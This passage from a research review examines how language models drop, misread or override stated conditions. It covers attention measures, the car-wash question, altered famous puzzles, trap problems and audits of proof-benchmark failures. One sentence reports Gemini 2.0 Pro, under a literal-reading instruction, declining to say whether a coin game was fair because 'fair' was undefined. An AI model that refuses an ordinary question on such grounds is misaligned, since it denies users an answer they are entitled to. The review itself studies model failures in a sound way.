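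Gamage tested one possible cause by adding descriptions of 20 cloud-computing tools, about 10,000 tokens in all, to some of the conversations. At turn 5, this cut compliance with the bullet-point rule from 73% to 50% in Mistral and from 60% to 10% in Qwen. In two other models, Gamage also tried neutral descriptions of similar length. These accounted for 38% of the increase in rule-breaking in Gemini 2.5 Flash and none of it in Llama 3.3 70B. So extra text can cause a model to break rules, but its content seems to matter more than its length, which we would not expect if extra text simply diluted the model's attention.

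Both this study and Vasileva's use rules about the form of a text. Neither tests whether a mathematical condition such as "not divisible by 4" fades in the same way.

### Does the model look at the condition?

To produce each token, a language model takes weighted averages of information from the earlier tokens, using weights called attention. Each layer has several attention heads, and the weights within each head add up to 1. Researchers can easily read these weights, so they can measure how much attention goes to the words that state a condition.

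Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) found in *When Thinking Fails* that a chain of thought can make models worse at following instructions. They used IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with one to three constraints that a program can check. Llama-3-8B satisfied 75.2% of the constraints when it answered directly and 59.0% when it reasoned first. Thirteen of 14 models did worse with reasoning, although the strongest lost little (Claude 3.7 Sonnet went from 90.6% to 90.2%). When the researchers read the responses, they found that models often planned the content and then neglected a simple word limit, or added a helpful explanation that broke a rule.

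To look for the reason, they had GPT-4o mark the tokens in each prompt that state a constraint. They define constraint attention at step t of the response as

αₜ = (1 / (L·|C|)) · Σₗ Σⱼ aⱼ(l, t),

where C is the set of marked tokens, L is the number of layers, and aⱼ(l, t) is the weight on marked token j in layer l, averaged over the heads. It is the average weight that one constraint token receives. During the final answer, it was usually lower if the model had reasoned first. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model, it fell further on the prompts where reasoning did harm.

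Some of this fall happens simply because the text gets longer. Suppose a model spreads its attention evenly over all the tokens so far. If it answers a 100-token prompt directly, each prompt token gets a weight of 1/100 at the start of the answer. After 300 tokens of reasoning, each gets 1/400, even though the constraint's tokens still get as much weight as any others. This effect would explain the larger fall in the failed cases only if their reasoning was longer, but Li and colleagues found no meaningful correlation between the length of the reasoning and the result.

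Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*, found that models fail some problems they had already solved when the prompt adds constraints that their correct solutions happened to meet, such as a minimum number of sentences. With the constraints added, Qwen2.5-7B solved only 86.5% of the mathematics problems it had solved before, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 96.7%. Not all of the loss comes from the constraints. In six models, rewording the problems to the same length without adding constraints lowered the share solved by 2 to 7 points, compared with 9 to 14 points when constraints were added.

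In one failure, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to add up three people's crabs while writing at least 18 sentences and avoiding the word "metal". Bo has 40 crabs, Monic has 4 fewer than Bo, and Rani has 10 more than Monic. The model correctly found 36 for Monic and 46 for Rani, but then wrote that 40 + 36 + 46 = 86. The correct answer is 122, and 86 is the total without Monic's crabs.

Qi and colleagues measure attention to added constraints using the smallest set of tokens that together hold half of a head's attention. They divide the fraction of that set that states an added constraint by the fraction of the whole context that does. If constraints make up 4 of the 40 tokens in the set and 5% of the context, the score is 10% / 5% = 2. Failed mathematics solutions had higher scores than successful ones, and the gap widened towards the end.

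| | Li and colleagues | Qi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of failure | The response breaks a constraint | The solution to the problem is wrong |
| Comparison | Answers with and without reasoning | Failed and successful solutions |
| Layers | All | Last four |
| Adjustment for context length | None | Divides by the constraints' share of the context |
| Attention to constraints in failures | Lower | Higher |

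Both results could be true. Models in the first study may break formatting rules because they attend to them too little. In the second study, too much attention to formatting rules may leave too little for the conditions of the mathematics problem, so the model loses track of the problem. But Qi and colleagues did not measure attention to those conditions, so this is only a guess.

Length could also produce both results, because a longer context lowers the first measure, as shown above, but can raise the second. If the model in the example keeps the same 4 constraint tokens among its top 40 while the context grows to 2,000 tokens, its score on the second measure doubles to 4. Longer failed solutions would therefore tend to score higher even if the model attended to the same constraint tokens.

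The attention results are correlational. Telling a model to reason first caused more broken rules, and adding constraints caused more wrong answers, but neither study changed the attention weights to see whether the answers changed with them. A model that has made a mistake may attend more to its instructions because of the mistake.

### A condition with too little influence

In February 2026 a question spread on social media: if you want to wash your car and the car wash is 50 metres away, should you walk or drive? Most models answered that you should walk, although the car has to be at the car wash. The prompt doesn't state this condition, so the model must infer it from the goal. This makes the case somewhat different from a dropped condition in a mathematics problem.

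Models averaged 40% on questions of this type in *BrainBench* (2026), a collection of trick questions. *BrainBench* attributes the errors to models having the necessary knowledge but failing to activate it. Wrong answers alone can't show this, because a model without the knowledge would give the same ones.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, varied the distance to the car wash from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and measured how strongly seven open models preferred walking. Six of the models favoured walking at short range and switched to driving between 200 metres and 3 kilometres, whereas a model that treated the car's presence as a requirement would favour driving at every distance. The preference for walking fell with distance much as it did for a trip to a coffee shop, but with a roughly constant shift towards driving. So the condition affected the answer, but a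 short distance could outweigh it.

In *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) looked for the missing step inside two open models. As a model reads a prompt, each layer produces a hidden state for each token, which is a long list of numbers. A linear probe is a simple classifier that uses a weighted sum of these numbers to predict which of two classes the prompt belongs to. If it predicts well on prompts it was not trained on, the hidden state contains information that separates the classes.

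Li, Krishnan and Padman used 100 everyday scenarios, each in one version where a hidden constraint applies and one where it does not. A probe could tell the versions apart 94.5% of the time in Qwen3-14B and 88.0% of the time in GPT-OSS-20B, against 50% for guessing. Its output correlated only weakly with the models' preference for the right answer (0.13 and 0.22). The researchers conclude that the models represent the constraint but make little use of it.

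The probe result is correlational, and its scenarios come from an older benchmark. When Li, Zhang and colleagues audited 100 of the benchmark's pairs, only 4 differed by a minimal edit, and the two versions differed in length by about ten words on average. A probe could therefore score well by detecting differences in wording unrelated to the constraint. Such a probe would also predict the model's answer poorly.

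Activation patching tests whether a hidden state causes a change in the model's answer. Researchers run the model on one prompt, save a hidden state, and then run the model on a second prompt, replacing the corresponding state with the saved one. Any change in the answer must come from the replacement. Li, Krishnan and Padman saved the last token's hidden state from a prompt that states the constraint explicitly, then inserted it when the model read the version that leaves the constraint unstated.

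Inserting an internal state into Qwen3-14B, a technique called patching, raised the model's preference for the right answer over the tempting one from 1.40 to 7.78 nats (a logarithmic unit), which multiplies the odds of the right answer by about 590. Patching the same state into prompts where the constraint did not apply changed the preference by only 0.84 nats. In GPT-OSS-20B, patching had almost no effect (−0.07 nats).

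The Qwen result shows that this hidden state helps control the answer. It is less clear whether it does so by carrying the constraint, because by the last token it may already contain the answer. The small effect on the other prompts is evidence against the state containing the answer, since a copied answer should have changed those results too. The averages also don't show how many wrong answers became right, because Qwen already leaned towards the right answer before patching.

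Li, Krishnan and Padman describe a constraint that is present in GPT-OSS-20B but that the model does not use. However, they patched only one layer and acknowledge that patching several might work. The causal evidence that a model holds a constraint without using it properly therefore comes from one model.

### Removing the condition

A right answer does not prove that the model used the condition either. Suppose someone wants to buy a gift card at the car wash instead of washing a car. The car no longer has to be there, so walking is the better choice. A model that says "drive" in both cases got the washing question right without using the condition.

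When Li, Krishnan and Padman removed the constraint in this way, 11 of 14 models did worse than on the original questions, seven of them by more than 10 percentage points. Llama 4 fell from 79% to 51%. So some of the correct answers to the original questions seem to come from a habit of choosing the more cautious option.

The size of these drops is doubtful, partly because of the loose pairs and partly because of the grading. The judge model for the older benchmark was given the original constraint when it graded answers. To test how much this matters, Li, Zhang and colleagues removed the constraint from questions but still gave it to another judge, GPT-5.4, which marked 95 of 96 correct answers as wrong.

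Their newer benchmark, CORE-100, avoids both problems. It has 100 pairs, and the two versions in each pair differ by a small edit, such as changing a couch to a lamp. Human raters confirmed that each edit reverses the preferred action, and the models chose between two options, so no judge was needed. For some of the ten models, the table shows how often each chose the action that the constraint calls for. A perfect model would score 100% in the first column and 0% in the second.

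| | Constraint applies | Constraint removed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% |

The models usually changed their answer when the constraint was removed, which is evidence that most of their successes came from using it. But all ten models applied absent constraints more often than they missed real ones. Claude Opus 4.6 looks perfect in the first column, yet in 19 of the 100 scenarios it usually chose the same action in both versions, so its right answers in those scenarios are not evidence that it used the constraint.

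Models still make the kind of mistake seen in the original car-wash problem. When the constraint was that an object must be at the destination, the ten models chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with 92% or more for other kinds of constraint. When asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres put on a car, they said "drive" only 46% of the time.

Stating the constraint helped the models that tended to miss it. Li, Zhang and colleagues added either a sentence stating the constraint ("the couch is far too heavy to carry") or an irrelevant one of the same length about the couch's fabric. The relevant sentence raised Llama 4 Scout's score by 16 points more than the irrelevant one did, and GPT-OSS-120B's by 12. For models that rarely missed the constraint, the difference was at most 7 points.

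## When do models solve a familiar problem instead of the one given?

A model may also drop a condition because the rest of the problem resembles one that appeared many times in its training data. Famous puzzles and textbook exercises are likely to be in that data because they appear all over the web, usually with their standard solutions. If a new problem differs from a famous one by a single word, the model may restate it as the famous one and solve that correctly.

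To test for this, researchers take a well-known problem that models can solve and change one condition so that the standard solution fails. They then check whether the model still gives the standard answer. The gift-card version of the car-wash question works much the same way.

*Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (Malek, Ge and colleagues, 2025) altered 97 puzzles to make them trivial. In one of the originals, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons, and when two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. The question is whether they can all end up the same colour. They can't, because two colours would first have to become equal in number. Each meeting changes the difference between two colours by 0 or 3, and the starting differences are 2, 2 and 4, so no difference can reach 0. The altered version starts with 15 purple chameleons, which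 can pair off with the 15 yellow ones to leave only maroon. Models did well on the original puzzles but often failed the altered ones.

To test whether the altered puzzles were too hard for the models, Malek and colleagues rewrote 64 of them in an unfamiliar setting with the same logic. The chameleons, for example, became football fans who switch teams. Every model did better on the rewritten versions, which suggests that the resemblance to the famous puzzle caused at least some of the failures.

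### One changed word

*Recitation over Reasoning* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the model's error is easy to locate. A boat that sails at 15 km/h in still water travels downstream from A to B for 8 hours in a current of 3 km/h. How long does the return trip take? The boat goes downstream at 15 + 3 = 18 km/h and covers 144 km. It returns at 15 − 3 = 12 km/h, which takes 12 hours.

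The altered version replaces "traveling" with "drifting". A drifting boat moves only as fast as the current, so it covers 3 × 8 = 24 km, and the return trip takes 2 hours. OpenAI's o1 again answered 12 hours. Its first step gave the downstream speed as 15 + 3 = 18 km/h, which assumes that the boat moves under its own power, as in the original problem. The remaining steps are correct for that problem. The model seems able to interpret "drifting", because it detected the change when the prompt used "floating" and "drifting" together.

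The boat problem belongs to RoR-Bench, a Chinese-language benchmark with 158 pairs of text problems and 57 pairs of image problems. Seventeen people collected the originals, mostly brain teasers and children's exercises, and altered them by changing the wording as little as possible. Each altered problem had to require a completely different method, so changing a number was not enough. At least one moderator then checked each pair.

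The scores of 23 models fell by an average of 52 percentage points on the text problems. The last column of the table gives the results when Yan and colleagues told the models to take the altered problems literally.

| Model | Original | Altered | Altered, read literally |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 86% | 23% | 26% |
| o1 | 86% | 30% | 41% |
| GPT-4.5 | 81% | 27% | 37% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77% | 27% | 35% |

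The altered set includes 32 problems with no solution, which also test whether a model answers as if every exercise had one. Models did especially badly on these, and o1 got 14% right. But these problems account for little of the drop, since o1's score on the altered set would rise only from 30% to about 34% without them.

### Are the models correcting typos?

A one-word difference from a famous problem could also be a typo. Chatbot users often make slips, and a model that answers the question they meant to ask, without comment, is usually helpful. On this view, o1 gave a sensible answer to the boat problem, and the benchmark should not have penalised it.

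Yan and colleagues controlled for this objection with the literal-reading instruction, in which they told the models that the problems were guaranteed to be correct and that they must follow the literal wording. Scores on the altered problems rose by about 5 points on average but remained 47 points below the original scores, so deliberate correction of typos seems to explain only a small part of the drop. The control is imperfect because a model that disregards the word "drifting" could also disregard the instruction.

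The instruction also lowered Gemini 2.0 Pro's score on the original problems from 82% to 44%, partly because the model became pedantic. For example, when asked whether a coin game was fair, it refused to answer because the problem did not define "fair".

Yan and colleagues also tried including the original problem and its solution in the prompt as an example for the model to compare with the altered problem. Across nine leading models, this raised scores on the altered problems by an average of 5 points, or 12.5 when combined with the literal-reading instruction. In one original problem, four people must cross a river with a single swimming ring. Someone has to bring the ring back after each crossing, and the best time is 17 minutes. In the altered version, three of the four can swim, so two can swim across while the other two share the ring, and everyone is across in 10 minutes. Even with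 the original in the prompt, o1 had someone bring the ring back when solving the altered version.

GPT-4o, which Yan and colleagues used to grade the answers, had the same trouble. They gave it the correct answers but also had to instruct it not to challenge them, because otherwise it would challenge the altered problem instead of the model's answer.

Some altered problems can reasonably be read in more than one way. In one RoR-Bench pair, two cars that were driving towards each other now drive "in the opposite directions", and the expected answer is that they never meet. GPT-4.5's response included the point that, in English, cars approaching each other also travel in opposite directions. To reduce this ambiguity, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025), in *PHANTOM RECALL*, reworded any altered puzzle for which a model found an unintended but valid answer. Models were nearly perfect on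 the 25 original puzzles and still did much worse on the 149 altered ones.

### What the reasoning shows

In its chain of thought, a model sometimes decides that the problem contains a mistake. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, collected examples with ReasoningTrap, a set of 84 mathematics problems and 80 puzzles. One puzzle alters Fibonacci's problem about a breeding pair of rabbits by making the pair permanently infertile, so the number of rabbits never changes. A reasoning model dismissed this reading as trivial, took the rabbits to be "temporarily infertile", and calculated the usual Fibonacci growth. Another puzzle states that it is not a Tower of Hanoi problem, but the model treated the statement as a typo and solved the Tower of Hanoi.

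Jang and colleagues call this pattern input distrust. They also describe one pattern in which the model keeps reinterpreting a plain statement and another in which it attends to only some of the instructions.

For the mathematics set, GPT-4o-mini wrote five altered versions of each of 220 competition problems. A stronger model, o4-mini, solved the 1,100 versions and checked that they were consistent, solvable and different from the originals. A person with mathematical expertise then reviewed them, and 84 remained. The puzzles are variations on ten classics, altered to make the answer trivial.

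The checks let some faulty items through. Of the six mathematics items the paper prints, two have a wrong answer in the key and one has no answer. One asks for all real x such that (x² + 2x + 1)/(x² − 1) = 2, and the key gives 3 and −1, but x = −1 makes the denominator zero. A model that correctly answered 3 would be marked wrong. Another key gives 1/36 as the minimum of an expression that can be as low as 1/84. A third item asks for the least value of a + b, which doesn't exist because b can be any number above 1.

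These faults make the absolute scores unreliable, but they matter less for comparing the same model with reasoning on and off. On the puzzles, Qwen3-32B got 68% right without reasoning and 37% with it, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell from 73% to 53%. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 66% either way. Longer reasoning gives a model more chances to discard an odd condition. But on the altered MATH problems, o4-mini improved from 27% to 39% when it was set to reason more.

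Jang and colleagues argue that the models understood the changed conditions and then overrode them. In 96% of Qwen3-32B's reasoned responses to the puzzles, a judge model found evidence of understanding in the first 15 paragraphs. The test was lenient because a response passed if any part of it resembled any step of the correct solution. The rabbit example is more convincing because the model considered the literal meaning before rejecting it.

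As a remedy, the paper proposes an algorithm that restates the problem automatically, but tests only simpler measures. One was a hint that the problem contained no typos and that the model must follow the instructions. The best of three versions raised Qwen3-32B's score on altered AIME problems from 30% to 43% without lowering its score on the originals. Cutting the reasoning off after 2,000 tokens raised the score on the altered problems to 51% but lowered it on the originals from 73% to 29%.

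### Predicting the wrong answer

A model's accuracy may fall on an altered problem because the problem is harder or ambiguous, the answer key is wrong, or the model makes an arithmetic error. To test whether the model is solving the familiar problem instead, researchers can work out beforehand the wrong answer that the familiar method would give, then check whether the model returns it.

Ran, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science*, tested this with 67 altered textbook problems, which they call traps. For each trap, they stored a program that computes the answer the familiar method would give. They counted a model as caught only if every number it returned was within 2% of that program's answer. They ran each trap three times on each of nine configurations (a model with reasoning either on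 or off), for a total of 27 runs per trap.

One trap problem involves two balls, each 4 cm in diameter, on a frictionless plane at latitude 43°N, with their centres 8 cm apart. Someone pushes them straight at each other at equal speed, and the Earth's rotation deflects both to their right. The problem is to find how fast they must go to just miss each other.

The standard solution assumes that the deflection is small. Each ball reaches the midpoint after a time S/(2v), where S is the distance between the centres and v is the speed. By then it has moved sideways by fS²/(8v), where f depends on the latitude. The balls just miss if their combined sideways movement equals the diameter d, which gives

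v = fS² / (4d).

In the trap, the balls must move apart by 4 cm while each travels only about 4 cm forward, so the deflection isn't small. The exact formula is

v = f(S² − d²) / (4d),

and its result is 25% lower. If the balls were 100 metres apart, the two formulas would agree to better than one part in a million. The size of the balls would then matter as little to this approximation as a slack constraint does to an answer, and a solver could get used to ignoring it.

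Only 5 of the 27 runs gave the right answer. Eighteen runs, from seven of the nine configurations, gave the predicted wrong answer. The table shows this trap and three others that caught several models.

| Change to the textbook problem | Correct answer | Predicted wrong answer | Runs returning it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balls are large for their distance apart | 2.98 × 10⁻⁶ m/s | 3.98 × 10⁻⁶ m/s | 18 of 27 |
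| Winds are at 80°N, where the Earth's curvature matters | −17.8, 27.8, 19.4 | 0, 10, 10 | 12 of 27 |
| Low-pressure centre becomes a high-pressure one | 13.8 m/s | 8.5 m/s | 9 of 27 |
| "East wind" becomes "eastward wind" | −0.001 °C/s | +0.001 °C/s | 8 of 27 |

Unrelated mistakes would rarely produce such matches. If the wrong answers to the ball problem were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale over a tenfold range, fewer than 2% of them would fall within 2% of the predicted value. That is less than one of the 22 wrong answers, but 18 fell that close. Because so many wrong answers agree, self-consistency, which takes the most common answer, would select a wrong one here.

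The evidence is weaker if other mistakes could easily lead to the same answer. An east wind blows from the east and an eastward wind blows towards it, so a model that kept the textbook's meaning would get the sign wrong, but so would a model that made an unrelated sign error. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) reports that several models still answered "switch" to a version of the Monty Hall problem, a puzzle about choosing between doors, in which switching is the wrong choice. The only options are to switch or stay, so any mistake about which is better leads to "switch".

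A match shows which calculation the model probably did, but not why. The model may have memorized that particular exercise, or it may apply the standard formula to every problem of that kind. Ran and colleagues found almost no change in accuracy when they altered only the numbers or the wording of their textbook problems. This suggests the models were applying a familiar method rather than repeating a memorized answer.

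Other models do seem to be biased towards remembered answers. *ReverseMath* (2026) rewrites problems so that a different quantity is the unknown, and finds that models sometimes give the answer to the original problem. In one case, a model correctly calculated 100 − 101 = −1, decided that the result could not be negative, and wrote 100 − |−1| = 20. The correct value is 99, and 20 was the answer to the original problem. Models gave the original answer more often on older benchmarks, which are more likely to be in their training data.

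### Which changes catch models, and does reasoning help?

Of the six kinds of trap that Ran and colleagues tested, the hardest were those like the ball problem, which fall outside the range where a standard approximation holds. Across all configurations, the models solved 42% of these, compared with 63% of the traps about overlooked geometry and 78% of those about signs and directions. They did better on the other three kinds. The ball problem gives no warning that the usual formula no longer applies, so the solver has to check without being asked.

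To control for differences in general ability, Ran and colleagues measured how often each model failed traps whose original problems it had solved. Reasoning lowered this failure rate for every model tested both with and without it.

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7% | 3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 21% | 6% |
| Qwen-3.6-27B | 21% | 11% |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 36% | 29% |

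Jang and colleagues mostly found the opposite. They tested older models, and their puzzles become trivial once the solver accepts the changed condition, whereas most of these traps need a proper calculation. Either difference could explain why the results disagree.

The failure rates include ordinary mistakes as well as predicted wrong answers, so they don't measure how often models solve a familiar problem instead of the one given. They probably also understate how easily a trap can mislead the strongest models, because GPT-5.5 proposed 62 of the 67 traps, and Ran and colleagues kept a trap only if a leading model could solve it. Some traps came from problems on which several models had already given the same wrong answer, so not all the predictions were made blind.

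The most capable models that Ran and colleagues tested on the traps were GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which also failed 3% of them with reasoning. Developers have since released stronger models, so the results don't show how common the failure is in late 2026. Newer models probably fail fewer traps of this kind, because the failure rate fell as models became more capable. But some of the strongest configurations failed the ball problem along with the weak ones, which is a reason for caution about that prediction.

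## How many benchmark failures come from solving a changed problem?

To estimate how much of a model's ordinary failure comes from solving the wrong problem, researchers sort its failed benchmark attempts by cause. Trap problems can't provide this estimate because researchers design them to make models fail. Four such audits of benchmark failures from 2025 and 2026 include a category close to a lossy reduction. Their results differ widely, partly because they define that category differently.

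### What final answers hide

A benchmark that grades only final answers misses dropped conditions that don't change the answer, so an audit of the failures understates how often the model drops conditions. Suppose a model attempts the running example 100 times with random bounds, drops "odd" in 20 attempts and makes an arithmetic error in 10 others. Dropping "odd" gives a wrong answer for only about half of all bounds, so about 10 of those 20 attempts count as failures. If every arithmetic error leads to a wrong answer, there are about 20 failures in total. Dropping "odd" accounts for about half of these failures, but for two-thirds of the errors the model made.

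*Mathematical Proof as a Litmus Test* (Guo, Liu et al., 2025) argues that proofs are better material for studying how models fail, because a proof has to set out its steps and one bad inference can invalidate it. The paper also points out that popular benchmarks leave few failures to audit. A set of AIME problems has only 30 items, so a model that scores 90% fails three.

Requiring a proof also makes a lucky correct answer less likely. A solver who has to prove a formula for every bound can't safely drop "odd", because dropping it leaves the answer unchanged for some bounds but not all. However, a person or model then has to judge the whole argument, which is much harder than comparing two numbers.

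### Changed targets in proofs

Guo and colleagues compiled RFMDataset, a benchmark of 200 proof problems from middle school to undergraduate level. They gave each problem once to ten reasoning models from 2024 and 2025, including OpenAI's o1 and o3 and two versions each of DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Accuracy ranged from 14% to 59.5%, and about 1,400 of the 2,000 proofs were incorrect. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the proofs and could mark several kinds of error in the same proof.

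The relevant category is "Transformation Error", in which a proof replaces the target claim with one that is weaker or not equivalent. In one example, a proof meant to establish that a series converges shows only that its terms approach zero. The terms of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … approach zero, but the sum grows without limit, so the replacement claim can be true when the original is false.

Four categories of error were the main causes of failure for all the models: steps that break a rule of logic or algebra, hidden assumptions, vague arguments and incomplete proofs. Transformation errors were among the remaining categories, whose proportions Guo and colleagues describe as relatively low.

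Changed targets were more prominent in harder problems. *ComBench* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 100 olympiad combinatorics problems, giving each model four attempts per problem. Of the 4,000 proofs, 2,945 fell short of full marks. The most common primary reason was that the proof lacked the central idea (41.2%), followed by "Wrong Mathematical Target" (588 proofs, or 20.0%).

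That category covers proofs that solve a different statement, optimize the wrong quantity, or use an incorrect final value. A model can get the final value wrong without changing the problem, as it would if it reduced the running example correctly and then multiplied 6 by 15 wrongly. The 20% may therefore include many ordinary mistakes.

*ADVANCEDMATHBENCH* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the idea of a lossy reduction. It tests models on 245 proof problems at undergraduate and doctoral level, and one of its error types, "Problem Misinterpretation", is a misreading that leads the model to solve a different problem. In the paper's example, a model replaces the condition |x| > M with x > M and so omits the case where x goes to minus infinity. Omitting that case can change whether a claim is true. For example, e⁻ˣ approaches zero as x goes to infinity but grows without limit as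 x goes to minus infinity.

The counts combine misinterpretation with "Wrong Proof Intent", where, for example, a model declares a true proposition false and looks for a counterexample. These strategy-level errors made up 41 of 94 failures (43.6%) by GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting, and 48 of 177 (27.1%) by Intern-S2-Preview-35B, a smaller open model. Since the percentages cover both types, they are only upper limits for misinterpretation.

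The two models made nearly the same number of strategy-level errors. GPT-5.5's share is larger because it made far fewer errors of other kinds, including 26 reasoning errors against the other model's 81, so the larger share isn't evidence that stronger models misread problems more often. In ComBench, the stronger models changed the target less often, both in number of proofs and as a share of failures. GPT-5.5 did so in 32 of its 400 proofs, or 18% of its failures, while Nemotron-Cascade-2, a small open model, did so in 106 of 400, or 30% of its failures.

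### Does the most frequent error do the most harm?

An audit that only counts errors can't show which ones caused the failures. In *TopoBench*, Maniparambil, Hoehing and colleagues (2026) therefore inserted errors into partial solutions and measured how much accuracy fell.

TopoBench has 900 grid puzzles of six kinds. In Bridges, the solver joins numbered islands so that each has as many bridges as its number, no bridges cross and all the islands are connected. In Undead, the solver places monsters in a grid with mirrors so that the number visible along each line of sight matches a clue. The nine models tested could not run code, and a program checked each solution against all the rules. The best model, GPT-5 mini, solved 24% of the hard puzzles.

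For the audit, GPT-5 mini read 750 reasoning chains written by DeepSeek V3.2, an open model whose full reasoning is visible, and gave each chain up to three labels. The chains covered five of the six kinds of puzzle. The shares below are out of the 455 chains that ended in failure. The last two columns show how many percentage points accuracy fell when Maniparambil and colleagues inserted each error.

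| Error | Share of failures | Loss on Bridges | Loss on Undead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premature commitment: persists with a provably wrong configuration | 32% | 20.8 | 11.3 |
| Constraint forgetting: makes a move that breaks a rule | 4% | 10.6 | 11.3 |
| State-tracking failure: describes a board that doesn't match its own moves | 18% | 7.8 | 11.7 |
| Repeated reasoning: goes through nearly the same moves again | 33% | No effect | No effect |
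| Representation drift: changes how it represents the problem | 33% | Not tested | Not tested |

The most common label, at 76%, was explicit surrender, meaning the model gave up or asked for a solver. Maniparambil and colleagues treat surrender as a result of failure because it never occurred before the model had written about 22,000 tokens.

In the insertion experiments, DeepSeek V3.2 received roughly the first 15% of a correct solution and had to finish it. Each condition used 300 puzzles of each kind. The first insertion simulated constraint forgetting by adding one violation at the last step, such as a crossing or an extra bridge, without pointing it out. The second simulated premature commitment by replacing the correct opening with one that went wrong at the first move and ended before any violation became obvious. The third simulated a state-tracking failure by altering one bridge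 cell in each of the last three pictures of the board while leaving the written list of moves intact.

Repeated reasoning makes the prompt longer, so the researchers controlled for length. They inserted two rounds of following a wrong path and backtracking into some prompts, and repeated parts of the correct solution in others of the same length. Neither change lowered accuracy. Repeated reasoning seems to be part of searching for a solution, not a cause of failure.

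Frequency was a poor guide to harm. Repeated reasoning was about eight times as common as constraint forgetting but did no measurable harm. According to Maniparambil and colleagues, forgetting a constraint is harmful because the model can't detect the error by comparing its picture of the board with the list of moves. The two still agree, and only a check against the puzzle's rules reveals the error. After a state-tracking failure, they disagree, so the model can notice the mismatch.

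DeepSeek V3.2 still recovered from many of the violations. It normally solves about 74% of Bridges puzzles and 44% of Undead puzzles, and its accuracy was similar with the unmodified openings. The 10.6-point loss on Bridges therefore means that it still solved about six out of seven puzzles it would otherwise have solved. On Undead, it still solved about three out of four.

The experiment measures how much harm an error does once it occurs, but a harmful error can't explain many failures if it is rare. If the labels are right, preventing every case of constraint forgetting would rescue at most 4% of the failed attempts. Premature commitment was both frequent and harmful, so it is a better candidate for a major cause.

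### Losses that the label "constraint forgetting" can miss

The 4% figure may underestimate how often DeepSeek V3.2 lost a condition. The label applies only when the model makes an explicit move that breaks a rule, but a model can also lose information earlier, when it translates the puzzle into another form.

Maniparambil and colleagues saw such a translation in the Bridges chains. The model typically labels the islands, lists the possible connections and writes an equation for each island's number. It then works with the equations and doesn't draw the grid again, so this is a full reduction. If the model misreads one island's number, every later step can be correct for the wrong puzzle. A judge might label the result as premature commitment or miss the misreading.

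Changing the format of the puzzles gives some evidence that models lose information at this stage. In a plain-text grid, a token can straddle two cells, so rows of equal length may become different numbers of tokens. When the researchers rewrote the grids as integers separated by commas, Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy on Bridges rose from 58.0% to 95.3%. The rules and puzzles were the same, so misreading the grid must have caused many of the earlier failures. But on Undead, DeepSeek V3.2's accuracy fell from 44% to 18% with the new format.

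In another test, DeepSeek V3.2 could query a program that tracked the board and listed each island's remaining bridges and legal moves. Its accuracy on hard Bridges puzzles rose from 40% to 50%. Maniparambil and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty in Bridges is extracting the constraints from the grid, not reasoning with them. The gain is consistent with the format results, but it amounts to five more solutions out of 50 puzzles, which could be chance.

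Representation drift might also count as a changed problem, since the model's version of the puzzle shifts as it works. Including it would raise the share from 4% to between 33% and 37%, depending on how many chains have both labels.

### How category boundaries change the totals

The other audits have the same difficulty. For example, RFMDataset lists proving only one direction of an "if and only if" statement as an example of both a transformation error and "Incomplete Proof", one of the four dominant categories. If a judge labels these cases "Incomplete Proof", changed targets look rarer than they are.

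The next table shows where three kinds of loss would most naturally fall in each proof audit.

| What the proof does | RFMDataset | ComBench | AdvancedMathBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumes that a space is finite-dimensional | Hidden assumption | False lemma | Unjustified assumption |
| Treats x > M but not x < −M | Wrong division into cases | Incomplete case analysis | Problem misinterpretation |
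| Proves an upper bound but not that anything reaches it | Incomplete proof | Proof closure gap | Incomplete argument |

The first two rows are both added assumptions under the definitions used for reductions, because each proof covers only some of the problem's cases, but Kong and colleagues put them in different groups. The third row changes "find the maximum" into "find an upper bound on the maximum", although a model that couldn't get any further would leave the same gap. To tell these apart, a judge would have to know whether the model treated the bound as a complete answer.

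For AdvancedMathBench, the effect on the totals is easy to calculate, since each failure has one main category.

| Errors counted as a changed problem | GPT-5.5 | Intern-S2 |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy-level errors only | 41 of 94 (44%) | 48 of 177 (27%) |
| Also assumption errors | 53 of 94 (56%) | 65 of 177 (37%) |
| Also structural errors, mostly incomplete arguments | 55 of 94 (59%) | 83 of 177 (47%) |

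The wider totals overcount changed problems, because assumption errors include theorems that the model misapplied in the middle of an otherwise faithful proof. In ComBench, adding incomplete case analysis raises the share only from 20.0% to 23.8%. The choice of what to count matters most for RFMDataset, where including hidden assumptions and incomplete proofs would make changed problems a major cause of failure instead of a minor one. Even in Yoshida and colleagues' manual review of Llama's errors on MATH, the share is 9% if only ignored conditions count and up to 14% if added conditions count too.

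The four audits also differ in almost everything else, so their percentages can't be added or averaged.

| Audit | Failures | Who judged them | Closest category | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | About 1,400 proofs by ten models | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Transformation error | Relatively low |
| Zhang and colleagues | 2,945 proofs by ten models | Gemini 3.1 Pro (scores) | Wrong mathematical target | 20.0% |
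| Kong and colleagues | 271 proofs by two models | A specially trained verifier (verdicts) | Strategy-level errors | 43.6% and 27.1% |
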